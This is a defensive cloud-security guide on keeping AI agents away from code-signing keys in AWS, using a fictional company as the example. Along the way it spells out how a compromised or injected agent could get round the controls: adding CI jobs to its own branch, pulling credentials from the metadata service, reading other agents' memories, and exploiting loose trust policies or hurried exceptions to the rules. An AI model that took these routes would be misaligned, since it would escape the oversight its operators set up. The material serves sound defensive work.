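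The objection is right about accounts in general, but it is much weaker against a separate account for keys, which needs one boundary and only a few connections across it. Mistakes at that boundary are also easier to notice. If Larkfield forgets a permission between two accounts, a release fails and someone reports it the same day. An unneeded permission in a shared account causes no such failure, so the company may not discover it until someone has used it to forge a signature.

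Cost is a weaker objection, since the accounts themselves are free. A small company can begin with three accounts, one each for management, agents and keys. Giving each of Larkfield's 40 agents its own account would not make the keys any safer. It would protect the agents from each other, which is a reasonable but separate aim, and it would add many policies.

### Larkfield's accounts

Larkfield chooses one organisation with ten accounts. The account numbers are invented.

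| Account | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| management | 100000000001 | Organisation policies and billing |
| security | 100000000002 | Sign-on administration, central deployment, security tools |
| logs | 100000000003 | Logs from every account |
| code-agents | 200000000001 | 21 coding agents, including those in build jobs |
| support-agents | 200000000002 | 10 support agents |
| finance-agents | 200000000003 | 6 finance agents |
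| product | 300000000001 | The payroll application |
| build | 300000000002 | Release builds, with no agents |
| login | 300000000003 | The login server |
| keys | 400000000001 | The three signing keys and the signing service |

The signing service is a small program that checks each request before it uses a key. The other three coding agents remain on laptops, whose users can sign in only to the code-agents account. Two administrators manage the keys account from separate laptops that run no agents.

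The login server has its own account because the support agents exchange data with the payroll application. If the server and the application both ran in the product account, an agent that broke into the application could move on to the server and request tokens. The payroll application doesn't need access to the keys account because it checks login tokens with the public key.

Larkfield permits the following flows and no others.

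| From | To | What crosses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-agents | build | Proposed source changes | An engineer reviews and merges each one |
| support-agents | product | Support tickets and replies | Ticket interface only |
| finance-agents | keys | Payment requests | The signing service collects them from a queue, and a person approves each |
| build | keys | Digests of releases | Release key only |
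| login | keys | Contents of login tokens | Login key only |
| management | keys | Organisation policies, emergency administration | Two named people |
| security | All except management and keys | Deployments and sign-on assignments | No agents in the security account |
| All | logs | Log records | Write only |

Two of these flows carry material from agents towards a key. The finance agents write payment requests that a program in the keys account has to read, so each request should be a short form with fixed fields. The code agents' route is longer but riskier, because their code runs in the build account, which is allowed to request release signatures. The reviewing engineer is the only check between these agents and the key.

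The security account could also put the keys account at risk. Larkfield tells its sign-on administrators to leave the keys account alone, and AWS describes policies that restrict an administrator to listed accounts. But somebody who took over the whole security account might remove such a restriction, so Larkfield runs no agents there. If Larkfield later wants its coding agents to write deployment templates for the whole organisation, it should first move the keys account to a second organisation.

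### Google Cloud and Azure

The nearest Google Cloud equivalent of an AWS account is a project. Folders group projects, and an organisation contains all of them. A permission granted on a folder or on the organisation applies to every project beneath it, so Larkfield would have to check the permissions granted at the levels above its keys project as well as those on the project itself.

In Google Cloud, programs run as service accounts. Each service account belongs to a project, but any other project can grant it access. By default that grant is enough, whereas AWS also requires the caller's account to allow the request. One service account can also act as another, which Google calls impersonation. The permission to do this can apply to a single service account or to every one in a project. An agent with that permission for the whole build project could act as the release program.

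A project therefore separates resources more than it separates identities. Administrators' power extends across the whole organisation, and the most senior administrators of the company directory behind it can make themselves administrators of the organisation. Larkfield should keep its keys in a project inside a dedicated folder, grant agents no permissions on that folder or anything above it, and list everyone who can impersonate a service account that has permission to sign.

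In Azure, resources belong to a subscription, but identities belong to a tenant, which is a company's directory in Microsoft's Entra ID service. Several subscriptions usually share one tenant, and an identity created for a program in one subscription can receive a role in any of the others. A separate subscription stops an agent that has no role there, but not an administrator of the tenant. A Global Administrator can give themselves the right to assign roles in every subscription, and an application administrator can add a password to an application's identity and then act as that application.

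Azure's identity boundary is the tenant, so a separate subscription protects a key less than a separate AWS account does. For Larkfield, a separate subscription for the keys would be enough as long as no agent can administer the directory. If agents create users, manage groups or register applications, the keys need their own tenant with different administrators. Under the older permission model in Key Vault, Azure's key service, anyone with the common Contributor role on a vault can grant themselves use of its keys, so a new vault should use the role-based model.

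## Locking the key account against every other account

Nobody from another account can access a new AWS account, except through the administrator role that links it to the management account. Larkfield can't keep its keys account that closed, because its release program and login server run in other accounts and need signatures. Larkfield has to give those two programs access without giving it to any agent.

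The keys account needs only a few roles. The table shows the roles for the release key. The login and payment keys have their own signer roles, and the login server has its own requester role.

| Role in the keys account | Who takes it on | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| ReleaseSigner | The signing service | Sign with the release key |
| ReleaseRequester | The release program in the build account | Send a digest to the signing service |
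| KeyAdmin | Two administrators | Change key policies, disable keys |
| EmergencyAdmin | Two named people, from the management account | Administer the account |

### Using a key and administering it

This is the policy on the release key. Here and below, the fragments omit the outer wrapper that AWS requires.

```json
{
  "Sid": "SignReleases",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["kms:Sign", "kms:GetPublicKey"],
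  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::400000000001:role/ReleaseSigner"}
},
{
  "Sid": "ManageKey",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["kms:DescribeKey", "kms:GetKeyPolicy", "kms:PutKeyPolicy",
             "kms:ListGrants", "kms:RevokeGrant",
             "kms:DisableKey", "kms:EnableKey"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::400000000001:role/KeyAdmin"}
},
{
  "Sid": "RecoverKey",
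  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "kms:PutKeyPolicy",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::400000000001:root"},
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalType": "Account"}}
}
```

In a key policy, the asterisk after "Resource" refers only to the key the policy is attached to. ReleaseSigner can sign but can't change the policy, so an attacker who takes over the signing service can't use that role to give anyone else access. KeyAdmin can't sign without first changing the policy to allow it, which leaves a log entry that a colleague may notice.

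The default list of administrator permissions in the AWS console is longer. Many of its entries are wildcards such as `kms:Create*`, and AWS notes that administrators automatically get any matching operation it adds later. The list also includes permission to schedule the key for deletion, unless someone clears that option. Larkfield lists each operation by name and leaves out deletion, because a deleted key, unlike a disabled one, cannot be restored.

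The RecoverKey statement prevents a lockout by letting the root user install a new key policy if someone deletes KeyAdmin. AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains that a principal ending in `:root` refers to the account, not the root user, so the statement needs a condition to limit it to the root user. Without the condition, any principal in the keys account could rewrite the key policy if its identity policy allowed that.

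Larkfield has also left out the default statement that lets identity policies control access to the key, so EmergencyAdmin's full administrator rights don't extend to it. EmergencyAdmin could still edit KeyAdmin's trust policy, assume that role and rewrite the key policy, so the trust policies in this account are as important as the key policy.

### What naming a whole account permits

The console can also add other AWS accounts as users of a key. Suppose a Larkfield engineer wants the coding agents to check signatures on test builds, and uses the console to add the code-agents account to the release key. The console writes `arn:aws:iam::200000000001:root` into the key policy with the standard permissions for a signing key, which are to describe the key, fetch its public key, verify signatures and sign.

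The engineer only needed the agents to verify signatures, but an agent that has taken over the code-agents account can now give itself permission to sign. The entry was also unnecessary, since the agents can verify signatures with a copy of the public key, without any permission on the signing key.

### Grants

A grant is a separate record attached to a key that allows one principal, or one AWS service, to perform listed operations even if the key policy doesn't name it. AWS services use grants for short jobs such as encrypting a disk. AWS considers grants alongside key policies and identity policies, and the holder doesn't have to mention the grant to use the permission.

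Four features make grants risky for a signing key:

- The holder can be in another account or another organisation, and can even be a whole account.
- Anyone whose permission to create grants comes from a policy can hand out any operation that a grant supports on that key, without holding the permission themselves. KeyAdmin could therefore let an outsider sign without ever gaining permission to sign. The console's `kms:Create*` includes this power.
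- One of the two available constraints ties the grant to data supplied with an encryption request. It works only with symmetric keys, so it can't limit what the holder of a signing key signs. The other ties a grant to requests made on behalf of a particular AWS resource.
- After an administrator revokes a grant, the holder may be able to use it for a few more minutes while the change spreads through KMS.

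Larkfield's signing keys need no grants, and its key policy gives nobody permission to create one. An administrator can still add that permission later, so a review of the key has to include the `ListGrants` command. The output may identify a grant's holder only by the name of an AWS service, and AWS's *Viewing grants* warns that this name can stand for several principals.

For accounts that do need grants, *resource control policy examples*, a collection from AWS, includes a policy that limits grants to AWS services. Another policy in the collection stops anyone from bypassing the KMS check meant to keep administrators from locking themselves out of a key.

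### Trust policies inside AWS

Every role in the keys account has a trust policy, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a key. This one is for ReleaseRequester:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::300000000002:role/release-build"}
}
```

The release program runs under the role release-build. If someone deletes that role and creates another with the same name, the new role gets no access, because AWS stores the original role's internal ID in the trust policy. An engineer who doesn't know this may see a release fail after routine maintenance and replace the role with something broader to get it working.

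| Principal in the trust policy | Who can take on ReleaseRequester |
|---|---|
| `arn:aws:iam::300000000002:role/release-build` | Programs running under that role |
| `300000000002` | Any principal in the build account whose identity policy allows it |
| `*`, if the caller is in Larkfield's organisation | Any principal in any Larkfield account, agents included, whose identity policy allows it |
| `*` | Any principal in any AWS account in the world whose identity policy allows it |

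Larkfield's agents satisfy the organisation condition in the third row because they run in accounts of the same organisation as the key account, so the condition doesn't keep them away from the keys. AWS widely recommends it for keeping out anyone outside the organisation, and it does that well. To separate agents from keys, the policy has to list accounts or roles.

### Jobs that run outside AWS

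Larkfield keeps its source code on GitHub. When an engineer merges a release, a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs the release program. The job needs the release-build role but has no AWS identity it can use to request it. Larkfield could store a permanent AWS access key on GitHub, but anyone who copied the key could use it until Larkfield deleted it from AWS.

The better method is workload identity, in which the platform that runs a program gives the program a short-lived, signed token that identifies it. These tokens follow the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. *How OIDC workload identity works* (Allam, 2026) explains how a GitHub job exchanges one for AWS credentials. GitHub signs a token that identifies the issuer, the service it is meant for (the audience) and the job (the subject). In Allam's example, the token expires after five minutes. The job sends it to AWS,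 which checks the signature against GitHub's public key, compares the contents with the requested role's trust policy, and returns temporary credentials.

GitHub uses the same issuer for all its customers by default. A trust policy that checks only the audience therefore accepts a job from any repository on GitHub, including, as Allam puts it, "one an attacker creates five minutes from now". The subject has to distinguish Larkfield's release job from all the others. The trust policy on release-build has this condition:

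```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
      "repo:larkfield@5501/payroll@7702:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
}
```

The numbers are GitHub's permanent IDs for the owner and the repository. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that subjects used to contain only names, so someone who took over an abandoned name could produce the old owner's subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have the IDs automatically. Older repositories keep the previous format until their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them. After that change, a policy written for the old format stops matching.

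An engineer in a hurry might try to accept both formats with a wildcard, such as `repo:larkfield*`. That also admits an outsider who registers the name larkfield-tools. Other loose conditions admit Larkfield's own agents:

| Subject condition | Jobs it admits |
|---|---|
| `repo:larkfield@5501/*` | Any job in any Larkfield repository |
| `repo:larkfield@5501/payroll@7702:*` | Any job in the payroll repository, on any branch |
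| `repo:larkfield@5501/payroll@7702:environment:release` | Any job that uses the "release" environment, on any branch GitHub's settings permit |
| `repo:larkfield@5501/payroll@7702:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch that use no environment |

The second row is the most dangerous for a company with coding agents. An agent usually saves its proposed change to its own branch and asks a person to merge it. If the agent can also edit the files that define automated jobs, it can add a job to its branch that requests a token, and the job runs before anyone reviews the change. The condition in the table's last row makes AWS reject that token, because the token's subject contains the name of the agent's branch.

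An environment is a named set of deployment rules on GitHub. When a job uses one, the token's subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch, so Larkfield would need to restrict the permitted branches in GitHub's settings. AWS can now also check some of the token's other fields. According to Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, these include the branch and the environment, so a trust policy can require both.

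AWS now refuses to create or change a role that trusts GitHub unless the trust policy includes a condition on the subject. However, AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* states that AWS does not check existing roles until somebody edits their trust policies. The check is meant to keep out other organisations' jobs, which a condition admitting every Larkfield repository would do. Larkfield therefore has to read the trust policies of its older roles itself and judge whether the conditions on its newer ones are narrow enough.

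GitHub jobs enter Larkfield's build account, and the keys account trusts no outside identity provider. But a loose condition in the build account can still let the wrong job get a signature, because release-build is allowed to assume ReleaseRequester. Someone who reviews only the keys account would miss the loose condition.

### Confused deputies

A confused deputy is a system with legitimate access that someone without access tricks into using it for them. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page is one example, but ordinary software can be a confused deputy too. Suppose Larkfield hires an outside company to check its cloud settings. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes how such an arrangement can go wrong:

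1. Larkfield creates a role called SettingsReader, whose trust policy lists the checking company's AWS account, and sends the company the role's full name.
2. A stranger becomes a customer of the same company and enters the name of Larkfield's role as if it were their own. Role names are not secret, and people can often guess them.
3. The company's system takes on SettingsReader, as the trust policy allows, and shows the stranger Larkfield's settings.

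The remedy is an external ID, a value that the checking company assigns to each customer and includes in every request it makes to AWS for that customer. Larkfield's trust policy requires Larkfield's ID. When the stranger enters the name of Larkfield's role, the company's system sends the stranger's ID, so AWS refuses the request. The company must choose the IDs itself, because a stranger who could choose their own might enter Larkfield's.

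An external ID separates the checking company's customers from each other, but not the users within one customer. If a Larkfield agent could log in to the checking service, the service would act for it with the correct ID. A role for the company in the keys account couldn't sign anything, but it would expose a full list of roles and trust policies, which would help an agent look for a way in. So Larkfield gives the company no role in that account.

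AWS's own services can be confused deputies as well. Suppose the signing program started automatically whenever a request file arrived in a storage bucket. The program would need a policy allowing S3, AWS's storage service, to start it. By itself, that policy would let S3 start the program on behalf of any customer, so an agent could create a bucket in its own account and connect it to the signing program. A condition prevents this:

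```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
  "Principal": {"Service": "s3.amazonaws.com"},
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:400000000001:function:sign-release",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceAccount": "300000000002"}}
}
```

`aws:SourceAccount` is the account the service is acting for, here the build account. The condition `aws:SourceArn` can narrow this to one bucket. AWS also has a condition on the source organisation, but that would again admit the agents' accounts.

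### What organisation-wide limits cover

The policies so far are attached to individual keys, roles and programs, and one careless edit can undo any of them. SCPs and RCPs never grant access, but they add a second barrier because nobody can change them from inside the keys account. The table combines AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* and *Resource control policies (RCPs)*.

| Caller or resource | Does an SCP apply? | Does an RCP apply? |
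|---|---|---|
| A principal in a member account, including its root user | Yes, from the caller's account | Yes, from the account that owns the resource |
| A principal in the management account | No | Yes, when it uses a member account's resource |
| A principal outside the organisation | No | Yes, when it uses a member account's resource |
| A service-linked role | No | No |
| A resource in the management account | Yes, for callers from member accounts | No |
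| A service missing from AWS's list for RCPs | Yes, with a few exceptions | No |

An SCP on the keys account (first row) limits only that account's own principals, so it doesn't affect an agent calling from the code-agents account. To block that call from the key side, Larkfield needs an RCP.

AWS services create service-linked roles to do their own work in a customer's account. These roles are a small risk here because AWS sets their permissions and an agent can't widen them.

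A bigger gap is that RCPs cover only some AWS services. In October 2026 the list included KMS, the Security Token Service, S3 and AWS's secrets store, but not AWS Signer (a managed code-signing service), AWS Private CA (which issues certificates) or CloudHSM. A company that signs with one of those three has to rely on the service's own policies and on SCPs. The list also leaves out Lambda, which runs the program in the S3 example, so no RCP could have replaced that program's source-account condition. Even within KMS, RCPs don't cover the permission to retire a grant or the keys that AWS manages for customers.

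SCPs are still useful on the keys account for limiting what its own administrators can do by mistake. One sample in AWS's *data perimeter policy examples* blocks principals from creating or changing trusted identity providers, so even an administrator of the keys account can't start accepting GitHub tokens there. The sample exempts any principal with a certain tag, but Larkfield removes that exemption because it doesn't plan to trust an outside provider in this account.

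If administrators switch off SCPs for the organisation, AWS detaches every one. Switching the feature back on reattaches only the default policy, which allows everything.

### An RCP for the signing keys

Larkfield attaches this RCP to the keys account:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyKeysAccountSigns",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["kms:Sign", "kms:CreateGrant"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": "*",
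  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {"aws:PrincipalAccount": ["400000000001"]}
  }
}
```

The rule blocks any caller whose account is not on the list from signing or creating grants. The list contains only the keys account, because only the signing service uses the keys. If the login server needed to call KMS directly, Larkfield would add the login account. Other accounts can still fetch public keys if the key policy allows it.

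This RCP doesn't stop a caller that has already taken on a role in the keys account, since AWS then treats the caller as a principal of that account. Larkfield therefore adds a statement about entry:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyListedAccountsEnter",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
      "aws:PrincipalAccount": ["400000000001", "300000000002",
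                               "300000000003", "100000000001"]
    },
    "BoolIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"}
  }
}
```

The listed accounts are keys, build, login and management. The last condition exempts AWS's own services, which must assume roles to run programs such as the signing service. Another statement denies `sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, the call that GitHub jobs use, to everyone without exception.

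### One request, policy by policy

Suppose a coding agent has gained full control of the code-agents account. It writes itself an identity policy that allows every KMS operation on every key. It finds the release key's full name in an old build log and asks KMS to sign a digest of its own program. These policies and grants bear on the request:

| Policy | Where it is | Effect on this request |
|---|---|---|
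| RCP | Keys account | Denies it, because 200000000001 is not on the list |
| SCPs | Code-agents account | Allow it, if Larkfield has added no limits of its own |
| SCPs | Keys account | Do not apply, because the caller belongs to another account |
| Key policy | Release key | Does not allow it, because no statement admits the agent |
| Grants | Release key | None exist |
| Identity policy | Agent's role | Allows it, because the agent wrote it |

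AWS looks for an explicit denial before anything else. It finds one in the RCP and refuses the request.

The agent's request would fail even without the RCP, because nothing in the keys account permits it. If the careless engineer had added the code-agents account to the key policy, both sides would allow the request, but the RCP would still deny it. The agent can get a signature only if Larkfield adds that account to the key policy and also fails to have the RCP in place.

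The agent can also try to enter the keys account by assuming the ReleaseRequester role. This would fail because the role's trust policy doesn't list the agent's role, and the RCP on entry denies the agent's account. None of these policies would help if the agent took over the release program in the build account, because its requests would come from the role Larkfield meant to admit. Only the signing service's own checks could distinguish them from genuine requests.

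### The rule that blocks release builds

Larkfield also wants to stop callers outside its organisation from assuming roles in its other accounts. AWS's *Effectively implementing resource control policies in a multi-account environment* gives a model RCP that denies `sts:AssumeRole` to any caller whose organisation ID differs from the company's own, except AWS services.

Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, considers this too narrow. Customers can check their settings against its rule *RCP should deny cross-account role assumption from outside the Organization*, which requires the RCP to deny two more calls on the same condition. One is for web tokens such as GitHub's, and the other is for SAML, a sign-on standard that many company directories use. Datadog says an outsider could otherwise get in through either call. An RCP that denies every operation in the token service also passes.

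That is a real gap, but the organisation ID can't close it. A GitHub job that presents its token is not yet an AWS principal. AWS states in *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* that the caller "is not an AWS identity". It belongs to no account, so it has no organisation ID. AWS treats the missing value as different from Larkfield's ID and applies the denial. Adding the suffix `IfExists` to the condition doesn't change this, despite its name.

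If Larkfield attached such an RCP to its whole organisation, its release job would fail the next time it ran. The trust policy on release-build would still be correct, but the RCP's explicit denial would override it. Staff who sign in through SAML would be locked out in the same way. The suggested exemptions in Datadog's rule cover AWS services and trusted partner accounts, but not callers without an account.

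Somebody then has to fix the release quickly, perhaps late on a Friday, and the quickest exceptions are the most dangerous:

- **Applying the denial only to callers that have an organisation ID.** The release works again. But an AWS account that belongs to no organisation has no ID either, so a stranger can avoid the denial by opening a new account.
- **Exempting the build account.** AWS's article shows how to do this with one extra line. The exemption covers every role in that account and every kind of caller, including ordinary requests from strangers' accounts, so only the trust policies still protect the roles that lead to the release key.
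- **Exempting roles with a certain tag.** This is narrower, but anyone who can tag a role can then exempt it. AWS adds an SCP that reserves the tag for one administrator role, and a rule that tagged roles accept only a named partner account. An engineer in a hurry may copy the exemption without either safeguard.

Larkfield should instead use the organisation ID only for `sts:AssumeRole` and write a separate rule for web tokens, based on what those tokens contain. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* takes this approach, first restricting which providers a company accepts and then which GitHub organisation. If GitHub is the only provider, one statement can do both:

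```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyLarkfieldGitHubJobs",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringNotLikeIfExists": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:larkfield@5501/*"
  }}
}
```

The denial also applies to tokens from other providers, because they have no GitHub subject. That can cause the same kind of failure again, since programs in AWS-hosted Kubernetes clusters often use this call to get their roles, with tokens from the cluster's own provider. The statement allows every Larkfield repository and only limits the damage from a bad trust policy, so the trust policy on release-build still has to specify the repository and branch.

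AWS strongly advises against attaching an RCP to a whole organisation without thorough testing. Larkfield can search its logs for all three calls, list the outside callers, and attach the RCP to a test account before the others. The search should cover several months to include quarterly jobs.

### Common mistakes and their repairs

| Policy mistake | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Default statement left on a signing key | Key policy allows `kms:*` to the key's own account | List the roles, and limit the account entry to recovery by the root user |
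| Agents' account added as a key user | Key policy contains an agent account's number | Remove it and give the agents the public key |
| Forgotten grant | `ListGrants` returns a holder that nobody can explain | Revoke it, and remove the permission to create grants |
| Whole account in a trust policy | Principal is an account number or ends in `:root` | List one role |
| Organisation ID used to keep agents out | Principal is `*`, with a condition on the organisation | List accounts or roles |
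| Loose GitHub subject | No subject condition, or a wildcard in it | Specify the owner, repository and branch, with their IDs |
| Outside company trusted without an external ID | Trust policy lists its account and has no condition | Require the ID it assigned, or delete the role |
| AWS service trusted without a source | Principal is a service, and no condition limits the source | Add the source account, and the source resource if possible |
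| SCP on the keys account meant to stop agents | Calls from other accounts still succeed | Use an RCP |
| RCP applied to a service it does not cover | The service is missing from AWS's list | Use the service's own policy, and SCPs on the callers' accounts |
| Organisation ID required of web tokens | Release jobs fail although the trust policy is correct | Write a separate rule based on the token's subject |
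| Hurried exception to an RCP | An exempt account, an exempt tag or a test for a missing organisation ID | Replace it with a rule for the one caller that needs it |

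## Giving agents identities that work only in their own account

The policies on Larkfield's keys account deny any agent's request for a signature. Policies in the agents' own accounts can deny these requests too, so the agents still can't sign if an engineer adds one of their accounts to a key policy by mistake.

### One role for each kind of work

Larkfield gives each kind of agent its own role: one for writing code, one for running tests, and one for preparing payments. AWS suggests starting the role names with `agent-role-`. Its activity log, CloudTrail, leaves a role's tags out of many entries, so investigators can trace what an agent did more reliably by the role's name than by its tags.

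A role can still allow more than a single task needs. Larkfield's coding agents share two roles, but each agent works on one change at a time. Larkfield therefore runs a launcher, a small program outside the agents' containers, which takes on the agent's role for each task and attaches a session policy that allows only that task's folder. According to AWS's *API Operations*, the request to take on a role can include one full policy and refer to up to ten stored ones. The launcher then passes the narrowed credentials to the agent. The agent must not be able to take on the role itself, because it could then leave out the session policy.

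No agent holds a permanent access key. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* ranks companies on five levels and places shared keys and static tokens at the lowest. If a shared key leaks, every agent that uses it is exposed until the company replaces it everywhere.

Roles also tend to gain permissions over time. AWS warns that teams often react to an access-denied error by adding the missing permission, without asking whether the agent should have made the request. Each addition looks too minor for a reviewer to object to.

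### The starter toolkit's default role

Many developers let a tool write the role for them. The starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosted service for agents, can deploy an agent with one command, which also creates the execution role the agent runs under. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that several of that role's permissions covered every resource of a given type in the account.

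| Permission in the default role | What a compromised agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Download container images | Copy the files of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Read and write agent memories | Read other agents' conversations or plant false entries |
| Use code interpreters | Run code under an interpreter's role, which may be stronger than the agent's own |
| Start other agents | Put a more privileged agent to work |

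An attacker also needed a hard-to-guess identifier to open another agent's memory. Unit 42 used the compromised agent's role to download the other agent's container image and found the identifier in a configuration file inside. With it, an attacker could read or alter the other agent's stored conversations.

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS clarified its position on 28 January 2026. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles. A warning helps only developers who read it, and prototypes often go into production still using their original role.

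The permissions Unit 42 describes do not include signing. But if a company kept its signing program in the same account, a compromised agent could download the program's image, along with any key file left inside it. The agent could also look for an interpreter whose role was allowed to sign. If the signing program and keys were in a separate account, the agent's overly broad role could not access the image or such an interpreter unless that account's policies allowed it.

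### A ceiling on each role

A permissions boundary is a policy that sets the most a role can do. AWS allows a request only if the role's identity policy and its boundary both allow it, so an engineer who later adds too much to the identity policy does less harm. Larkfield uses this boundary for its coding agents:

```json
{
  "Sid": "WorkFiles",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
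  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-code-work/*"
},
{
  "Sid": "NoPermissionsNoRolesNoSigning",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["iam:*", "sts:AssumeRole", "kms:Sign"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The second statement explicitly denies operations that the first already leaves out, because AWS still allows an operation missing from the boundary if a resource policy in the same account grants it to a particular session of a role. The explicit denial blocks that access too. Denying `iam:*` stops the agent from editing policies and from attaching a stronger role to a machine it starts.

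AWS's scale lists permissions boundaries on every agent role as a level-four measure. Level four is late for a company with signing keys, because one short policy is enough to cover all the coding agents. Larkfield also has a service control policy (SCP) that blocks the creation of any role without a boundary in the agent accounts.

### An organisation rule for each agent account

A boundary restrains one role. An agent that took over a different role in its account, such as an administrator's, would escape it. Larkfield therefore attaches an SCP to each agent account. This one is for code-agents:

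```json
{
  "Sid": "StayInThisAccount",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:iam::200000000001:role/*"
},
{
  "Sid": "NeverSign",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "kms:Sign",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The first statement denies every attempt to take on a role in another account. It applies to all principals in the account it covers, whatever their names or tags, so an agent can't avoid it by creating a new role. The rule causes Larkfield little disruption, because none of the permitted flows from its agents requires a role in another account.

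The SCP has two gaps. If an agent finds and uses credentials that belong to another account, AWS treats it as a principal of that account and applies that account's SCPs instead. The SCP also doesn't cover callers that present a web token, but the keys account already rejects those.

### The machine's own role

An agent with a narrow role may be able to get a second role from the machine it runs on. Every AWS virtual machine can query a metadata service at a fixed local address, and the service issues temporary credentials for the machine's role. Agents at Hugging Face obtained a machine role's credentials this way from inside a container.

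wcarlsen, in *AWS EKS vulnerability*, shows how little skill it takes on EKS, AWS's managed version of Kubernetes. From an ordinary container, three requests are enough:

1. The first request asks the metadata service for a session token.
2. The second presents the token and asks for the name of the machine's role.
3. The third asks for that role's credentials, and the service returns them.

The first step depends on the hop limit, the number of network links the reply containing the token may cross. A container usually has its own small network inside the machine, so the reply must cross two links to reach it. The limit may be two, depending on how a company sets up its cluster. With a limit of one, the reply reaches programs running directly on the machine but expires before it reaches the container.

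The hop limit protects only the newer version of the service. The older version returns credentials without requiring a token, so Larkfield has to switch it off as well. Both changes can break other software.

| Setting | What it stops | What may break |
|---|---|---|
| Require the newer version | Requests without a token | Tools that still ask for the older version |
| Hop limit of one | Containers with their own network | Tools that read network details or borrow the machine's role |
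| No host networking for agents | Containers that share the machine's network, for which one hop is enough | Some monitoring tools |
| Few permissions on the machine's role | Most of the damage if an agent gets the credentials anyway | Programs that relied on the machine's role |

wcarlsen found that AWS's load balancer controller had to receive its network's identifier by hand after the hop limit changed, and that a tool called Flux needed a role of its own to pull images. KBY Technologies' *Enforcing IMDSv2 Across the AWS Account Stops GitLab Runner's Docker Machine Executor* describes a build tool that asks for the older version every time it starts a machine. Once a company enforces the newer one, the tool can't start any. Two extra options fix it, but an engineer in a hurry might switch the old version back on for the whole account.

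The last row of the table matters most, because an agent that breaks out of its container runs directly on the machine, where the first three settings don't help. wcarlsen notes that machine roles in EKS can commonly pull images and often read stored parameters, where some teams store passwords. Larkfield gives each agent's container its own role and leaves the machine's role with only the permissions the cluster needs to run.

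Hosted services have had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that flaws in AgentCore's software kit could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes and reach AWS credentials.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's process

Some tools need a password or token that no cloud role can replace. Larkfield's coding agents, for example, need a GitHub token to propose changes. If the token is in the agent's own container, a planted instruction can make the agent print it or send it to a stranger.

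The alternative is to put the token in a separate tool process. The agent asks the tool to open a proposal, the tool adds the token to its call to GitHub, and the agent receives only the result. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that works like this. The agent runs in one container and each set of tools in another, with separate files and processes, and the platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it. The platform also gives each agent a network identity when it starts and deletes that identity when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes.

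Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials. Their evidence is a comparison of features across five platforms, and they do not report trying to attack their own. The design removes the easiest leak, but the agent can still ask the tool to use the token. A tool that forwards any request to GitHub gives the agent nearly everything the token allows, and one that lets the agent choose the destination may send the token to an attacker. Larkfield's tool always sends its requests to the same address. It can read files and open proposals, but it cannot merge anything or change the files that define automated jobs.

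On EKS, all containers in a pod, a group that starts together, normally receive the same AWS role. Running a tool in a separate container within the agent's pod can hide a GitHub token from the agent, but it doesn't keep the tool's AWS permissions from the agent. A tool with a stronger role than the agent's therefore needs its own pod.

AgentCore's token vault stores tokens for outside services separately for each agent and user, but the agent retrieves and holds the token. AgentCore's gateway instead calls tools for the agent, using the gateway's own role. Each gateway has only one role, so all agents allowed to use it share that role's access, and Larkfield would need a separate gateway for its finance agents.

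### AWS's workload identities for agents

A role identifies a kind of agent, so services can't easily distinguish between agents that share one. In December 2026 AWS previewed a way to give each running agent its own identity using SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, which identifies where the issuer has authority, and a path, which identifies the program. The issuer signs a document containing the name, and any service that trusts the issuer can verify the document.

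The most detailed account of how AWS does this is a Taiwanese news report, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026). The Security Token Service compares a program's actual running environment with a set of identity templates and issues a short-lived document if one matches. The preview supports EKS and AgentCore's runtime and gateway.

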